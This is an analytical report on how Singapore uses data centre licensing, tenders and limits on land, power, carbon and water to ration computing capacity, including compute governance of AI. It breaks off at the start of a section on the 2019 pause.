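# Data centre licensing as a way to govern AI computing capacity: Singapore's restrictions and the limits of land and power

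## Data centres, AI computing power and the permissions a government controls

A data centre is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computer servers along with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Banks, retailers and governments have relied on them for decades. Artificial intelligence has made them bigger, because AI companies train and run their models on thousands of accelerators at once. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs, suited to the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Compute is the processing power these chips supply.

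Data centre licensing, in the broad sense, means using public permissions to control the number and location of data centres and the terms on which they run. Governments, or companies they regulate, grant planning consent and electricity connections, and in some countries they also provide the land. Most states decide on these one project at a time, but Singapore has gone further. It paused new data centres in 2019, began rationing new capacity by tender in 2022, and in October 2026 passed a law under which nearly every large data centre will need a licence to operate. Because AI models run in data centres, whoever controls the permissions also has some control over AI, though it is not obvious how much.

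### Why the size of a data centre is a number of megawatts

Electricity reaches a data centre from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and cables carry it to racks of servers, with batteries and generators on standby in case the supply fails. Inside each accelerator, the current switches billions of tiny transistors to multiply and add the numbers that make up an AI model. Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it from the building use electricity too. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports International Energy Agency figures in which servers account for about 60% of a data centre's consumption, storage and networking for about 5% each, and cooling for 7% to 30%, depending on the building's efficiency.

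This is why the industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW) rather than floor space or servers. Owners replace servers every few years, and a rack of accelerators can draw many times the power of the ordinary rack it replaces. The transformers and cooling plant stay in place much longer, and they limit how much equipment the building can run. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, a conventional data centre is about 10–25 MW, while one for AI can reach 100 MW or more and then uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

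A bare figure in megawatts is ambiguous, since it might or might not include the cooling. Critical IT load leaves the cooling out. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), it means the maximum electrical power that a data centre is designed to supply to its computing and network equipment. It is a property of the design, so a half-empty building has the same critical IT load as a full one. The Bill treats a facility as a data centre only from 3 MW upwards, which CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* likens to the power demand of a major suburban mall. Even this definition left operators asking how officials would work the number out in practice. The government's closing note, in MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill*, leaves that for clarification before the licences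 begin. (MDDI is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information.)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and other overheads. It is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so at the ideal PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would go to computing equipment. A data centre with 10 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3 draws 10 × 1.3 = 13 MW from the grid when running at full capacity, including 3 MW for overheads.

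If the grid can spare only 13 MW, a building with a PUE of 1.25 can feed 13 ÷ 1.25 = 10.4 MW of equipment, 4% more than the 10 MW it could feed at a PUE of 1.3. A government short of power therefore has good reason to care about PUE, and Singapore's second tender required 1.25 or lower at full IT load, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. The full-load condition matters because the cooling plant draws some power however few servers are on, so a half-empty building has a higher PUE. PUE also doesn't measure whether servers are doing useful work, so power drawn by an idle server counts the same as power used for computing.

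### Singapore and three of its agencies

Singapore is a city-state of 724 square kilometres, according to the law firm Ashurst. Submarine cables that carry Asia's internet traffic come ashore there, which is a large part of its appeal to data centre companies. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) puts the country's data centre capacity at more than 1.6 gigawatts (1,600 MW), up from the official figure of 1.4 gigawatts in February (MDDI, 2026). The newer total includes 200 MW that the government awarded only in August (The Straits Times, *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*), so the increase does not reflect a building boom.

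JTC, the Singapore government's industrial landlord, manages more than 80% of the country's industrial land. JTC's *Industrial Land Rates* (2026) describes holdings totalling more than 6,800 hectares, a little under a tenth of Singapore's territory. Companies lease industrial land for 60 years or less, according to Hayward's profile of Singapore's land tenure, so it eventually returns to the state.

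The new law puts the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the digital regulator, in charge of data centre licences. According to the law firm Reed Smith, IMDA and the Economic Development Board (EDB) jointly decide which new data centre projects go ahead. EDB, which promotes investment, therefore also helps decide which projects to refuse.

### The permissions, in order

A company that wants to build a data centre needs five things, listed below in the usual order. Developers often pursue several at once, and a careful developer asks about power before signing a lease.

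| Step | What the developer needs | Who usually holds it | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Land | A plot or a lease in a zone that allows data centres | Private owners or a public land agency | JTC, for most industrial land |
| 2. Planning consent | Permission to build or to change a building's use, then building and fire approvals | A local or national planning authority | Urban Redevelopment Authority, then the building and fire authorities |
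| 3. Grid connection | An agreed supply of power | A network company under an energy regulator | SP Group, under the Energy Market Authority |
| 4. Water | A supply, and leave to discharge cooling water | A water utility or agency | Public Utilities Board |
| 5. Operating licence | Continuing permission to run the facility | A sector regulator, where such a licence exists | IMDA |

Planning consent in Singapore depends first on zoning. Data centres may be built on land zoned for industry or, in some cases, for business parks, and the approvals as a whole take from a few months to over a year, according to KWM's *Data Centres APAC Regulatory Guide* (2025), a law firm's survey of 13 markets. Chew and Seah write in *Singapore* that a builder may also need approval from the building authority for the works, from the civil defence force for fire safety, and from JTC, as landlord, for major works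 on its land.

The grid connection is usually the slowest step. In Singapore, applications go to SP Group, the grid company, and the Energy Market Authority's *Transmission Code* (2026) has a section on them. KWM puts the typical wait at more than two years, and the wait near Tokyo at more than ten. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, has a special application form for data centres, *Data Centre Customer Connection* (2026). Even with new power lines and smarter use of the energy system, 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity would still face connection delays in 2030, according to the model in *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026).

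Water requirements are easier to meet. A Singapore data centre that uses at least 60,000 cubic metres of water a year must meter its use and file an efficiency plan, and it needs approval before it discharges cooling water into the sewers. In Australia, Thailand and several other markets in KWM's survey, planning authorities consider water as part of their planning decisions.

The operating licence is the newest permission. Singapore's parliament passed the licensing law on 7 October 2026, and companies will need licences by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*.

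Refusing a data centre becomes harder for a government at each stage of approval. A government that owns the land can avoid refusing anyone by offering no plots, and developers will have lost nothing. By the planning stage, the developer has paid architects and engineers and will want reasons for a refusal. By the grid stage, other people bear costs too, because network companies plan their lines around the queue for connections. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) describes about 140 data centres, asking for some 50 gigawatts, in the queue for Britain's high-voltage network. Ministers think speculative applications have lengthened the queue, making network planning more expensive and delaying projects that would go ahead.

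Refusing an operating licence to a finished data centre would cost more than refusing any other permission, since it would mean switching off a building full of customers' machines. When Singapore consulted on its law in July 2026, operators asked for enough time to adapt, and MDDI promised existing data centres a transition period. A licence at that stage can set standards, but it is a poor way to decide whether the data centre should exist.

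Refusing early has two drawbacks. It works best for a state that owns the land, and one that does not must start with planning or grid controls. A government that offers no land also turns away the best projects along with the worst, without learning which are which.

### Pause, quota, tender, licence

Governments can use these permissions in four ways, and news coverage tends to run them together.

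A pause stops all new approvals, usually while officials decide what they want. Ashurst describes Singapore's 2019 pause as a way to gain time for a review, and Thailand froze approvals in 2026 while it wrote national standards. Because a pause requires no judgement about individual projects, it is quick to impose but hard to sustain.

A quota on its own limits how much new capacity can be built but does not determine who can build it. When Singapore prepared to reopen to new data centres in 2022, its plan allowed at most three, with a total IT load of up to 60 MW, over 12 to 18 months, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter*.

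Companies compete for a share of the quota through a tender, and officials choose among them on published criteria. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) records more than 20 proposals for 200 MW, of which four won 50 MW each. The tender also partly solves the problem of refusing projects early, when officials know little about them, because applicants have to lay out their plans before they receive land or power.

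A licence with conditions is a continuing permission. The regulator can fine a company for breaking the conditions or take the licence away. Of the four instruments, only the licence applies to existing data centres, because a pause, a quota or a tender affects only those not yet built. A licence can also strengthen a tender. A company may not keep the promises it made to win one, but Singapore's new law lets IMDA write those promises into the licence and enforce them.

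### Governing AI through its hardware

Singapore's ministers defend these controls by pointing to land, power, water and carbon. Some researchers also see the same facilities as a way to govern AI itself. T. Hwang was among the first to raise the idea, in a 2018 work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues first set it out in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere.

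The argument for governing AI through computing power begins with AI's three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published, and no government can then recall it. Chips are physical objects, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Compute also matters most for the strongest models, since the amount used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010. A government that controls compute could therefore see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding access.

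Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could control AI computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated among very few suppliers. Later policy proposals have relied on the first three reasons, often with little evidence that their proposed controls would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out to fill that gap. All four reasons concern chips, and they apply unevenly to buildings and power.

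Detectability carries over best to data centre licensing, because the case for it rests largely on the buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 MW, excluding cooling, and a load that size needs a large site and a lengthy permit process. A government that issues those permits does not need satellite images to find the project, because the developer has to apply. But Sastry and colleagues warn that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it, and when they wrote, most large ones held general-purpose machines.

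Officials can measure a data centre's megawatts as readily as they can count chips. But megawatts are a less precise measure of computing capacity, because the number of accelerators a megawatt can power changes with each generation of chips.

Excludability is weaker. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, but a state that refuses a site only keeps one company out of one place, and customers can rent computing from a data centre abroad. Approving a site does not settle who uses it either. The four winners in August 2026 were Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, whose business is renting space to others, so they, not the state, will choose most of the tenants. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a critique of the industry's efficiency claims, argues for going further and governing how scarce computing capacity is shared among workloads, which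 no building permit does.

Sastry and colleagues also considered a "compute quota", a legal limit on the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, but were unenthusiastic. A quota would raise prices, hurt the users who can least afford them and discourage investment in chipmaking. By itself, it would give a government no control over who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A cap on megawatts also does not let a government choose who gets the capacity, and one remedy is to allocate it by tender.

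The supply of land and electricity is far less concentrated than the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. The Singaporean state comes close to a monopoly on land and power within its borders, where JTC holds most of the industrial land and a single company runs the grid, but computing work can move abroad fairly easily. *Moving bits instead of watts* models the choice of data centre sites on the assumption that computing work can move between locations. This cut construction costs by 43.7–46.7%, and halving the permitted delay in reaching users, from 100 to 50 milliseconds, raised the share of capacity still stuck waiting by only about 3%. Those savings depend on countries dropping their barriers to data flows and to foreign data centres. The model also leaves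 out energy security and data security, two reasons a government might want the machines at home.

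## What limits data centre capacity in Singapore: power, carbon, land and water

Singapore's government wants more domestic computing capacity but rations it. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state who took the licensing law through parliament in October 2026, said that land, power, water and "our carbon budget" are finite, according to CNA. In March 2026, MDDI (2026) told an MP that the government had not set an upper limit in megawatts, and that it works within the country's resource constraints and long-term environmental commitments.

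Ministers therefore choose how much capacity to release. Carbon is their main limit today, because Singapore does not have enough low-carbon electricity. It has enough power stations for several more years of data centre growth, though that could change from 2031. Land and water limit capacity least.

### Power: enough capacity until about 2030

Power stations burning imported natural gas generate about 95% of Singapore's electricity, according to The Straits Times' *Tapping more fossil fuels, solar power, among Singapore's strategies*, and solar panels supplied 4.2% in the first half of 2026. The power stations can produce around 12 GW. Peak demand is 8.6 GW, according to The Business Times' *Inside Singapore's new five-year energy plan*.

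Not all of the gap between those two numbers is available. The Energy Market Authority (EMA) wants supply to exceed peak demand by at least 27%, so that there is enough power when plants break down or close for maintenance. This spare capacity, as a share of peak demand, is the reserve margin. In November 2025, EMA (2025) compared expected supply with two forecasts of peak demand, a base case and an upper bound that allows for additional data centres and advanced factories.

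| Year | Expected supply (GW) | Peak demand, base to upper (GW) | Reserve margin, base case | Reserve margin, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11.7 | 8.5–8.9 | 38% | 31% |
| 2028 | 13.5 | 8.9–9.7 | 52% | 39% |
| 2030 | 14.3 | 9.4–10.8 | 52% | 32% |
| 2031 | 13.5 | 9.6–11.4 | 41% | 18% |
| 2034 | 13.6 | 10.2–12.5 | 33% | 9% |

Peak demand could exceed even the upper forecast by about 900 MW in 2028, and by about 450 MW in 2030, before the reserve margin fell to 27%. For comparison, the 200 MW of data centre capacity that the government awarded in August 2026 would draw at most 250 MW at the tender's PUE of 1.25. That room could shrink further in 2031, when about 700 MW of plants more than 35 years old may retire while demand keeps rising.

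EMA has since raised its forecast for annual growth in peak demand over the next decade from 2.4–4.8% to 2.9–6.5%, according to CNA's *How Singapore is preparing to keep its power grid reliable*. It now expects peak demand of 9.9–13 GW in 2031. A 13 GW peak would require about 16.5 GW of supply. Five new gas-fired plants, totalling 3.14 GW, will raise capacity by 26% to roughly 15.1 GW. If demand reached 13 GW, Singapore would therefore be more than 1 GW short of the supply it needed, even if no old plant closed. EMA is evaluating proposals for more plants that would be running by 2032.

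Those plants take years to come online. EMA asked companies for proposals for the last of the five in April 2026, and the winner, Tuas Power, is due to have its 670 MW unit ready in December 2031, according to EMA. *Singapore's AI ambitions must make each megawatt work harder*, a commentary in The Business Times, argues that data centres can come online faster than the electricity system can expand to serve them. Tan See Leng, the energy minister, also stressed speed, saying "the fastest megawatt will be the winning megawatt" when he launched the five-year plan.

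Singapore also needs to expand its grid. It expects to invest up to S$5.3 billion in the grid between 2025 and 2029, 11 times as much as in the previous five years. It will build seven substations by 2031 and lengthen its transmission cables from 7,700 km to 9,100 km by 2030. Even when the country has spare generating capacity, a project may wait years for a connection because there is no suitable cable to its industrial estate.

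Singapore's reliance on one fuel, natural gas, is a further risk. Indonesian media have reported cuts in gas exports to Singapore. Singapore plans to raise its capacity to receive liquefied gas by ship from 10 million to 15 million tonnes a year by 2030.

Electricity imports could relieve both the shortage of plants and the dependence on gas. According to Enerdata's *Singapore energy report*, Singapore plans to import more than 6 GW of low-carbon electricity by 2035, about 70% of today's peak demand. Companies are working on 14 projects, with a combined capacity above 10 GW, to import solar, wind and hydropower from Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Vietnam and Australia. Some could start in 2028. But EMA left all of them out of its 2025 supply projections, and will count a project only when it is firm, for example when construction has begun. In the latest project, a consortium led by Sembcorp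 Utilities won conditional approval in October 2026 to import 1.3 GW. According to The Standard's *Singapore to expand power capacity by 26 percent in early 2030s*, a second interconnector with Peninsular Malaysia could carry up to 2 GW by 2030, alongside the existing 1 GW link. Surveys of the seabed for it began only in October 2026.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 2.75 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2019, which was 5.3% of Singapore's electricity, and 3.40 TWh in 2020, about 7%, according to MCI (2021), the ministry that is now MDDI. Analysts were still quoting the official 2020 figure in 2026. An MP asked in January 2025 what share data centres would reach once capacity had grown by a third, but MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) gave no percentage. Eco-Business' *How can Singapore's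 digital services be greener?* reports a projection of 12% by 2030.

The share can also be estimated from capacity, but the official figure of 1.4 GW could mean either IT load or total power, and MDDI has not specified which. When an MP asked in February 2026 for the "load capacity" of the country's data centres, MDDI answered only that total capacity exceeded 1.4 GW. The figure is more likely to mean IT load, because EDB has described it as "computing capacity" and the plan for the 2022 tender counted its megawatts as IT load. A total that adds tender awards to existing capacity makes most sense in the same unit.

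The estimate also needs a PUE and a utilisation rate, meaning the average share of the designed IT load that servers actually draw. Singtel, a Singapore telecoms company, gives the industry's average PUE as 1.55 to 1.59. MCI said in 2021 that Singapore's data centres did 5–10% better than others in the Asia-Pacific, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess. Utilisation is harder to pin down. Data centres rarely run full, and a quarter of them operate below 40%, according to survey results in Cundall's *SG Green* (2026), a report by an engineering consultancy. At 50%, the sum is:

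1.4 GW × 0.5 × 1.5 × 8,760 hours = 9.2 TWh a year

Singapore used 58 TWh in 2024, according to EMA's *Energy Consumption*, so data centres would account for about 16%. The table shows how much this estimate changes under different assumptions.

| Average utilisation | If 1.4 GW is IT load, with a PUE of 1.5 | If 1.4 GW is total power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 TWh (10%) | 3.7 TWh (6%) |
| 50% | 9.2 TWh (16%) | 6.1 TWh (11%) |
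| 70% | 12.9 TWh (22%) | 8.6 TWh (15%) |

A figure of 16% of Singapore's electricity is hard to reconcile with the official 7% for 2020. Data centres that use 3.40 TWh a year draw an average of 387 MW, including cooling. If Singapore already had 1.4 GW of IT load in 2020, its servers were drawing less than a fifth of what the buildings could supply, which seems implausibly low. Some of that capacity must have opened later, since the pause did not stop projects that were already approved. The official total of 1.4 GW may also include halls that operators have built but not filled. Reccessary's *Data center operators in Singapore seek more clarity on green roadmap*, by contrast, lists 87 facilities with only 886 MW. Data centres probably use between 10% and 16% of Singapore's electricity now, which would mean the country has reached or nearly reached the 12% projected for 2030.

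### Land: 35 megawatts per hectare

Singapore's next large site for data centres is on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the south-west coast that houses most of the country's petrochemical plants. JTC has set aside 20 hectares there for a low-carbon data centre park of up to 700 MW, or up to 35 MW per hectare, according to EDB's *Jurong Island marks 25 years with new low-carbon partnerships*.

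The park would hold about 35 MW per hectare, nearly twice the density of Singapore's existing data centres. Reccessary's count gives those about 5.1 million square feet, or 47 hectares, which is about 19 MW per hectare. To reach the higher density, developers will have to build upwards and pack more power into each rack. If they can, land is a minor obstacle, because the park takes up 0.3% of JTC's industrial holdings and all of Singapore's existing 1.4 GW would fit on 40 hectares at the same density.

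At a PUE of 1.25, the 700 MW park would draw 875 MW when full, about a tenth of today's national peak and more than any one of the five new gas units can produce. Even half full, it would use about 3.8 TWh a year, compared with the roughly 2.5 TWh generated by all the solar panels in Singapore. The authorities seem to have chosen the site with this demand in mind. PFI's *Jurong to house 700MW DC park* reports that EDB and JTC promoted the island's "ample power capacity", shared energy storage and new low-carbon fuels, but it found no clear dates for when the park would operate.

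Land limits data centres indirectly, because Singapore has little room for renewable energy. Solar can meet at most 10% of the electricity demand that officials project for 2050. According to EDB's *Jurong Island to host Singapore's largest green data centre park*, close to 300 hectares of Jurong Island, about a tenth of its area, will go to new energies such as greener fuels. That is 15 times the area of the data centre park.

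### Water: mostly NEWater

Many data centres in the tropics use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating some of the warm water. The minerals stay behind and build up, so operators regularly drain part of the remaining water and replace it. Evaporation and draining both use water, and the more heat the chips give off, the more water evaporates.

Most of the water supplied to data centres in Singapore is NEWater, according to the *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Data Centres' Use of Fresh Water* (2026) from the environment ministry (MSE). NEWater is treated used water that the Public Utilities Board (PUB), the national water agency, purifies again with fine membranes and ultraviolet light. Factories use most of it, and some goes into reservoirs. Its supply doesn't depend on rain, which matters because Singapore has few places to store rainwater. The minister didn't say how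 much water data centres use or what share of the national supply that is, though an MP had asked for both figures.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a data centre uses for each megawatt-hour its IT equipment consumes. The government wants it at or below 2.0 cubic metres within ten years. At half load, Singapore's 1.4 GW of IT capacity consumes about 6.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At a WUE of 2.0, data centres would use about 12 million cubic metres of water a year, or 34,000 a day, which is under 2% of the roughly 2 million cubic metres Singapore uses daily. Data centres that miss the target use more, but their WUE would have to be several times the target before water became the main constraint.

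Water use also affects power use. PUB needs electricity to push used water through its membranes, and a data centre that evaporates less water often has to run its chillers harder, which raises its PUE. The government has so far regulated water less strictly than power. Operators follow PUB's guidance on saving water, and the authorities will consult before making any efficiency standard compulsory, according to *AI推高算力需求 3兆瓦以上数据中心须符合能效要求* in the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao.

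### Carbon: the limit that binds now

Singapore expects its greenhouse gas emissions to peak in 2028 and aims to reach net zero by 2050. Because almost all its power comes from gas, every additional data centre adds to emissions unless its operator finds another source. EMA will limit new gas units to 0.355 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour, according to pv magazine's *Singapore requires hydrogen-ready capacity in 2031 generation tender* (2026). Older plants generally emit more. Even at the limit for new units, generating the 9.2 TWh estimated above would emit about 3.3 million tonnes a year.

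Singapore's trade ministry told parliament in January 2025 that 300 MW of extra data centre capacity was in line with the country's 2028 emissions peak. Running at half capacity with a PUE of 1.3, this would add about 0.6 million tonnes of emissions a year. The ministry did not say the same of larger amounts, and the government has tied capacity beyond 300 MW to low-carbon energy.

A carbon tax alone would not ration data centres. Large emitters, including power companies, pay S$45 a tonne in 2026 and 2027. An efficient new gas plant emits 0.355 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the tax adds S$16 per megawatt-hour, or 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre with 50 MW of IT load, half full and with a PUE of 1.25, would pay about S$4.4 million more a year if its supplier passed on the whole cost. Companies competing for scarce sites in Singapore can probably absorb that, which helps explain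 why the government also chooses among them by how green their power is.

Carbon can still limit data centre capacity even though the government is building gas plants. Tan See Leng has said that the government will help more plants enter the market if new investments need them. But semiconductor factories and electric vehicles will use much of that power, and building a plant does not commit the country to running it at full capacity on fossil gas. A plant that opens in 2031 and lasts 35 years would run until 2066, 16 years after the 2050 net-zero date, so it will have to change fuel, capture its carbon or close early.

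The best evidence that carbon limits data centre capacity is that the government offers more capacity to companies that use biomethane. Biomethane is made from food waste, manure and other organic matter. It is chemically the same as the methane in natural gas, so companies can burn it in the same turbines and send the power through the same cables. Using it adds no generating capacity and saves no land or water in Singapore. If the limit were a shortage of power stations, the government would have no more reason to approve a data centre running on biomethane than one running on fossil gas.

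The carbon limit is also the easiest for ministers to change, because they set the targets. They could let data centres emit more and demand deeper cuts elsewhere, though industry already accounts for around 65% of Singapore's emissions, including those from the electricity it uses, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore to tap biomethane as fossil gas replacement from 2028*. If the upper demand forecast proves right, a shortage of power plants will restrict data centres from 2031 whatever the targets are.

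### The Green Data Centre Roadmap

The government responded to the carbon problem with the Green Data Centre Roadmap, which Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, launched on 30 May 2024. The government promised at least 300 MW of additional capacity in the near term, and more for operators that use green energy. EDB put the additional green-energy capacity at another 200 MW.

In return, the government wants every data centre to become more efficient. According to *Singapore's Green Data Centre Roadmap* (2024), by the law firm Rajah & Tann, IMDA wants all data centres in Singapore to reach a PUE of 1.3 or below at full IT load within ten years. By then, it also wants them to meet the water target of 2.0 cubic metres per megawatt-hour and use only energy-efficient IT equipment.

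Most of the gains in PUE come from cooling. Operators can run their data halls warmer, so that chillers do less work, and install sensors that adjust the cooling to the load. Air can cool racks that draw less than 20 kW each. Denser racks, including those that hold many AI accelerators, need liquid cooling. The liquid can flow through a cooled rear door, through plates on the chips or around servers immersed in a tank. The Roadmap recommends that data centres mix these methods to suit each rack.

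### Does efficiency make room for growth?

Heng presented efficiency as a source of new capacity. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that Singapore hoped to "unlock" 300 MW by improving existing data centres. Whether it can do so depends mostly on how inefficient those data centres are.

If the existing 1.4 GW is IT load and its average PUE at full load is 1.5, the facilities can draw up to 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 GW. At a PUE of 1.3 they would draw 1.82 GW, freeing 280 MW of grid power. New data centres also need power for cooling, so at the same PUE the freed power would support 280 ÷ 1.3 = 215 MW of new IT load, about 70% of the 300 MW promised. If the 1.4 GW already includes cooling, that figure falls to about 145 MW.

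To support the full 300 MW, better PUE would have to free 300 × 1.3 = 390 MW. This requires a starting average of about 1.58, close to the industry average that Singtel quotes. Singapore's certification thresholds suggest that PUE may vary widely between facilities. Under BCA and IMDA's *Green Mark for Existing Data Centres* (2019), a facility at full load needed a PUE of 1.66 for the basic certificate and 1.39 for the highest. If the starting average were 1.4, lowering it to 1.3 would make room for only about 108 MW.

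Most of the savings will also arrive after the new load they are meant to offset, because operators have ten years to reach a PUE of 1.3, while the government promised the 300 MW in the near term. The government has not said how long existing facilities will have to meet the new law's PUE requirements, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback*. Judge (2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, warns in *PUE caps in Singapore will force data center upgrades* that older data centres will need significant investment. Judge adds that existing grants cover only IT systems, though Rajah & Tann list two EDB schemes that operators can use for cooling and electrical equipment.

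It is also unclear who gets the released power. The company that made the improvement still holds it through its grid connection, so the government can give it to a newcomer only if that company needs less from the grid and gives up the difference. An operator with spare space may prefer to use it for more servers.

More efficient servers could save more power than better cooling. A national standard from 2025 aims to cut IT equipment's energy use by at least 30%, according to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap* (2025). Applied to all 1.4 GW, that would free 420 MW of IT load, almost double the gain from PUE. But many operators rent out space and don't own the servers, so they can't decide when to replace them. For this reason, the authorities won't make server efficiency compulsory at first, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Customers who upgrade can keep their power allocation and fill it with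 more machines, and most probably will as demand for AI rises.

Efficiency gains therefore make room for growth, but mainly for more computing inside existing buildings. They can offset much of one 300 MW expansion, but not several, because a facility that has cut its power usage effectiveness from 1.5 to 1.3 has far less left to gain. Moving all 1.4 GW from 1.3 to 1.25 would free only 70 MW more. Singapore needs low-carbon power for further expansion.

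### What green energy operators can get today

The Roadmap initially listed four green energy sources: bioenergy, fuel cells with carbon capture, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and solar panels on or built into the walls of buildings. None is yet both cheap and plentiful. The government's 2025–26 tender required applicants to use at least 50% low-carbon power, which Judge expects to be expensive.

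Biomethane, a form of bioenergy, is the closest to being ready. In October 2026 EDB appointed three power companies to import it for a 15-year pilot. Keppel Energy and Sembcorp Utilities will each supply up to 120 MW and Tuas Power Generation the remaining 60 MW, and the first deliveries are due by the end of 2028, according to The Business Times' *Keppel Energy, Sembcorp Utilities and Tuas Power to supply biomethane*. Biomethane needs no new equipment, so most of its extra cost is in the fuel, which is more expensive than fossil gas, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *2028年底新加坡可进口首批生物甲烷 作为一种天然气替代品发电*.

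The 300 MW is enough to supply half the power for the winners of one tender. Their 200 MW would draw up to 250 MW at a PUE of 1.25, so half would be 125 MW. But manufacturers can buy from the same 300 MW, and supplying half the power of all existing data centres would take about 1 GW. Biomethane imports also depend on other countries having waste-based gas to sell.

Hydrogen is much further off. It is not yet commercially viable because the global market has grown more slowly than expected and costs have stayed high. Singapore requires new gas turbines to be able to run on at least 30% hydrogen by volume, but hydrogen holds only about a third as much energy as the same volume of natural gas, so a 30% mixture would get only about 11% of its energy from hydrogen. Ammonia, which is easier to ship, can carry hydrogen to Singapore, and part of a new S$75 million fund will pay for research into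 extracting it efficiently. Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen without burning it, are at the trial stage. The data centre company DayOne will test them at a new facility in Singapore, but cost and scale remain obstacles, according to Eco-Business' *Hydrogen fuel cells could ease Singapore's data centre power constraints*.

Solar panels on walls are a proven technology, but they can supply only a small fraction of a data centre's electricity. At the density of the Jurong Island park, a hectare of data centre running half full would use about 190 gigawatt-hours a year. A hectare of panels in Singapore generates around 2 gigawatt-hours a year, about 1% of that, and vertical panels catch less sun than those on a roof.

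JTC and the National University of Singapore planned to begin a study in 2026 for a small test data centre inside the Jurong Island park that would run on sources such as solar power and biofuels, according to JTC's *Data centre test bed powered by green energy on Jurong Island*. Nuclear and geothermal energy are further away. The International Atomic Energy Agency will assess in 2027 whether Singapore is ready to decide on nuclear power, and a study of deep geothermal plants is only starting.

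Imported electricity is the only option large enough to change the overall limit. Judge counts it as a possible source of low-carbon power for tender applicants, although it was not on the Roadmap's initial list. One 1.3 GW project could provide more than four times the capacity of the whole biomethane pilot. Imports would relieve the shortages of both generating capacity and room for carbon emissions, provided that the power arrives when data centres need it. Solar and wind would need batteries or reserve gas plants to meet that condition. Until developers start building the cables, an operator that must find low-carbon power before 2030 will depend largely on biomethane.

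## The pause on new data centres and the tenders that followed

Singapore started rationing data centres in 2019, well before it had a green energy plan for them. For about three years it offered no land for new ones. Since then it has released capacity through two tenders, awarding about 80 MW in 2023 and 200 MW in 2026. By comparison, it had approved 768 MW in the five years to early 2021, presumably mostly before the pause began.

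### A pause without a law

Parliament never voted on the pause. Officials told the industry about it in 2019, "implicitly" and behind closed doors, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium*. In early 2021 an MP, Louis Chua, asked whether a moratorium existed, what its terms were and when the government had announced it. Chan Chun Sing, then the trade and industry minister, confirmed a "temporary pause" in MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The government had stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped their development on existing state land.

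Singapore could do this because a company looking for an industrial site usually has to ask JTC for one. Many companies already leased factories and warehouses from JTC and could have asked to replace them with data centres, so the second half of the pause blocked those requests too.

As landlord, the government could decline to offer plots without having to define a data centre, choose a size threshold or name an end date, as it normally would in a statute. It could also act without warning, whereas a bill would have taken months to pass and given developers reason to rush in applications first. The drawback was that nobody outside government had a text to consult. Data Centre Magazine wrongly reported that the government had put all data centre building projects on hold, when in fact companies with approval carried on building.

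The pause formally covered only state land, but it seems to have reached further in practice. JLL, a property consultancy, reported that government agencies had approved no data centre construction on new or existing sites since 2019. A private landowner would still have needed planning consent and a large grid connection, and so could not have got around the policy by avoiding JTC.

Chan attributed the pause to the pace of approvals. In the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with a total IT capacity of 768 MW, compared with 12 totalling 307 MW in the five years before that. The average size had more than doubled, from 26 MW to 55 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, the 768 MW would draw about 1,075 MW from the grid at full load, an eighth of Singapore's current peak demand.

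Those figures understate how fast approvals were rising. Chan gave them in February 2021, so the "last five years" ran from about 2016 to 2020 and included more than a year of the pause. If approvals stopped in 2019, the government approved most of the 768 MW in three or four years, at around 200 MW a year, compared with 61 MW a year in the earlier period.

### What the pause left alone

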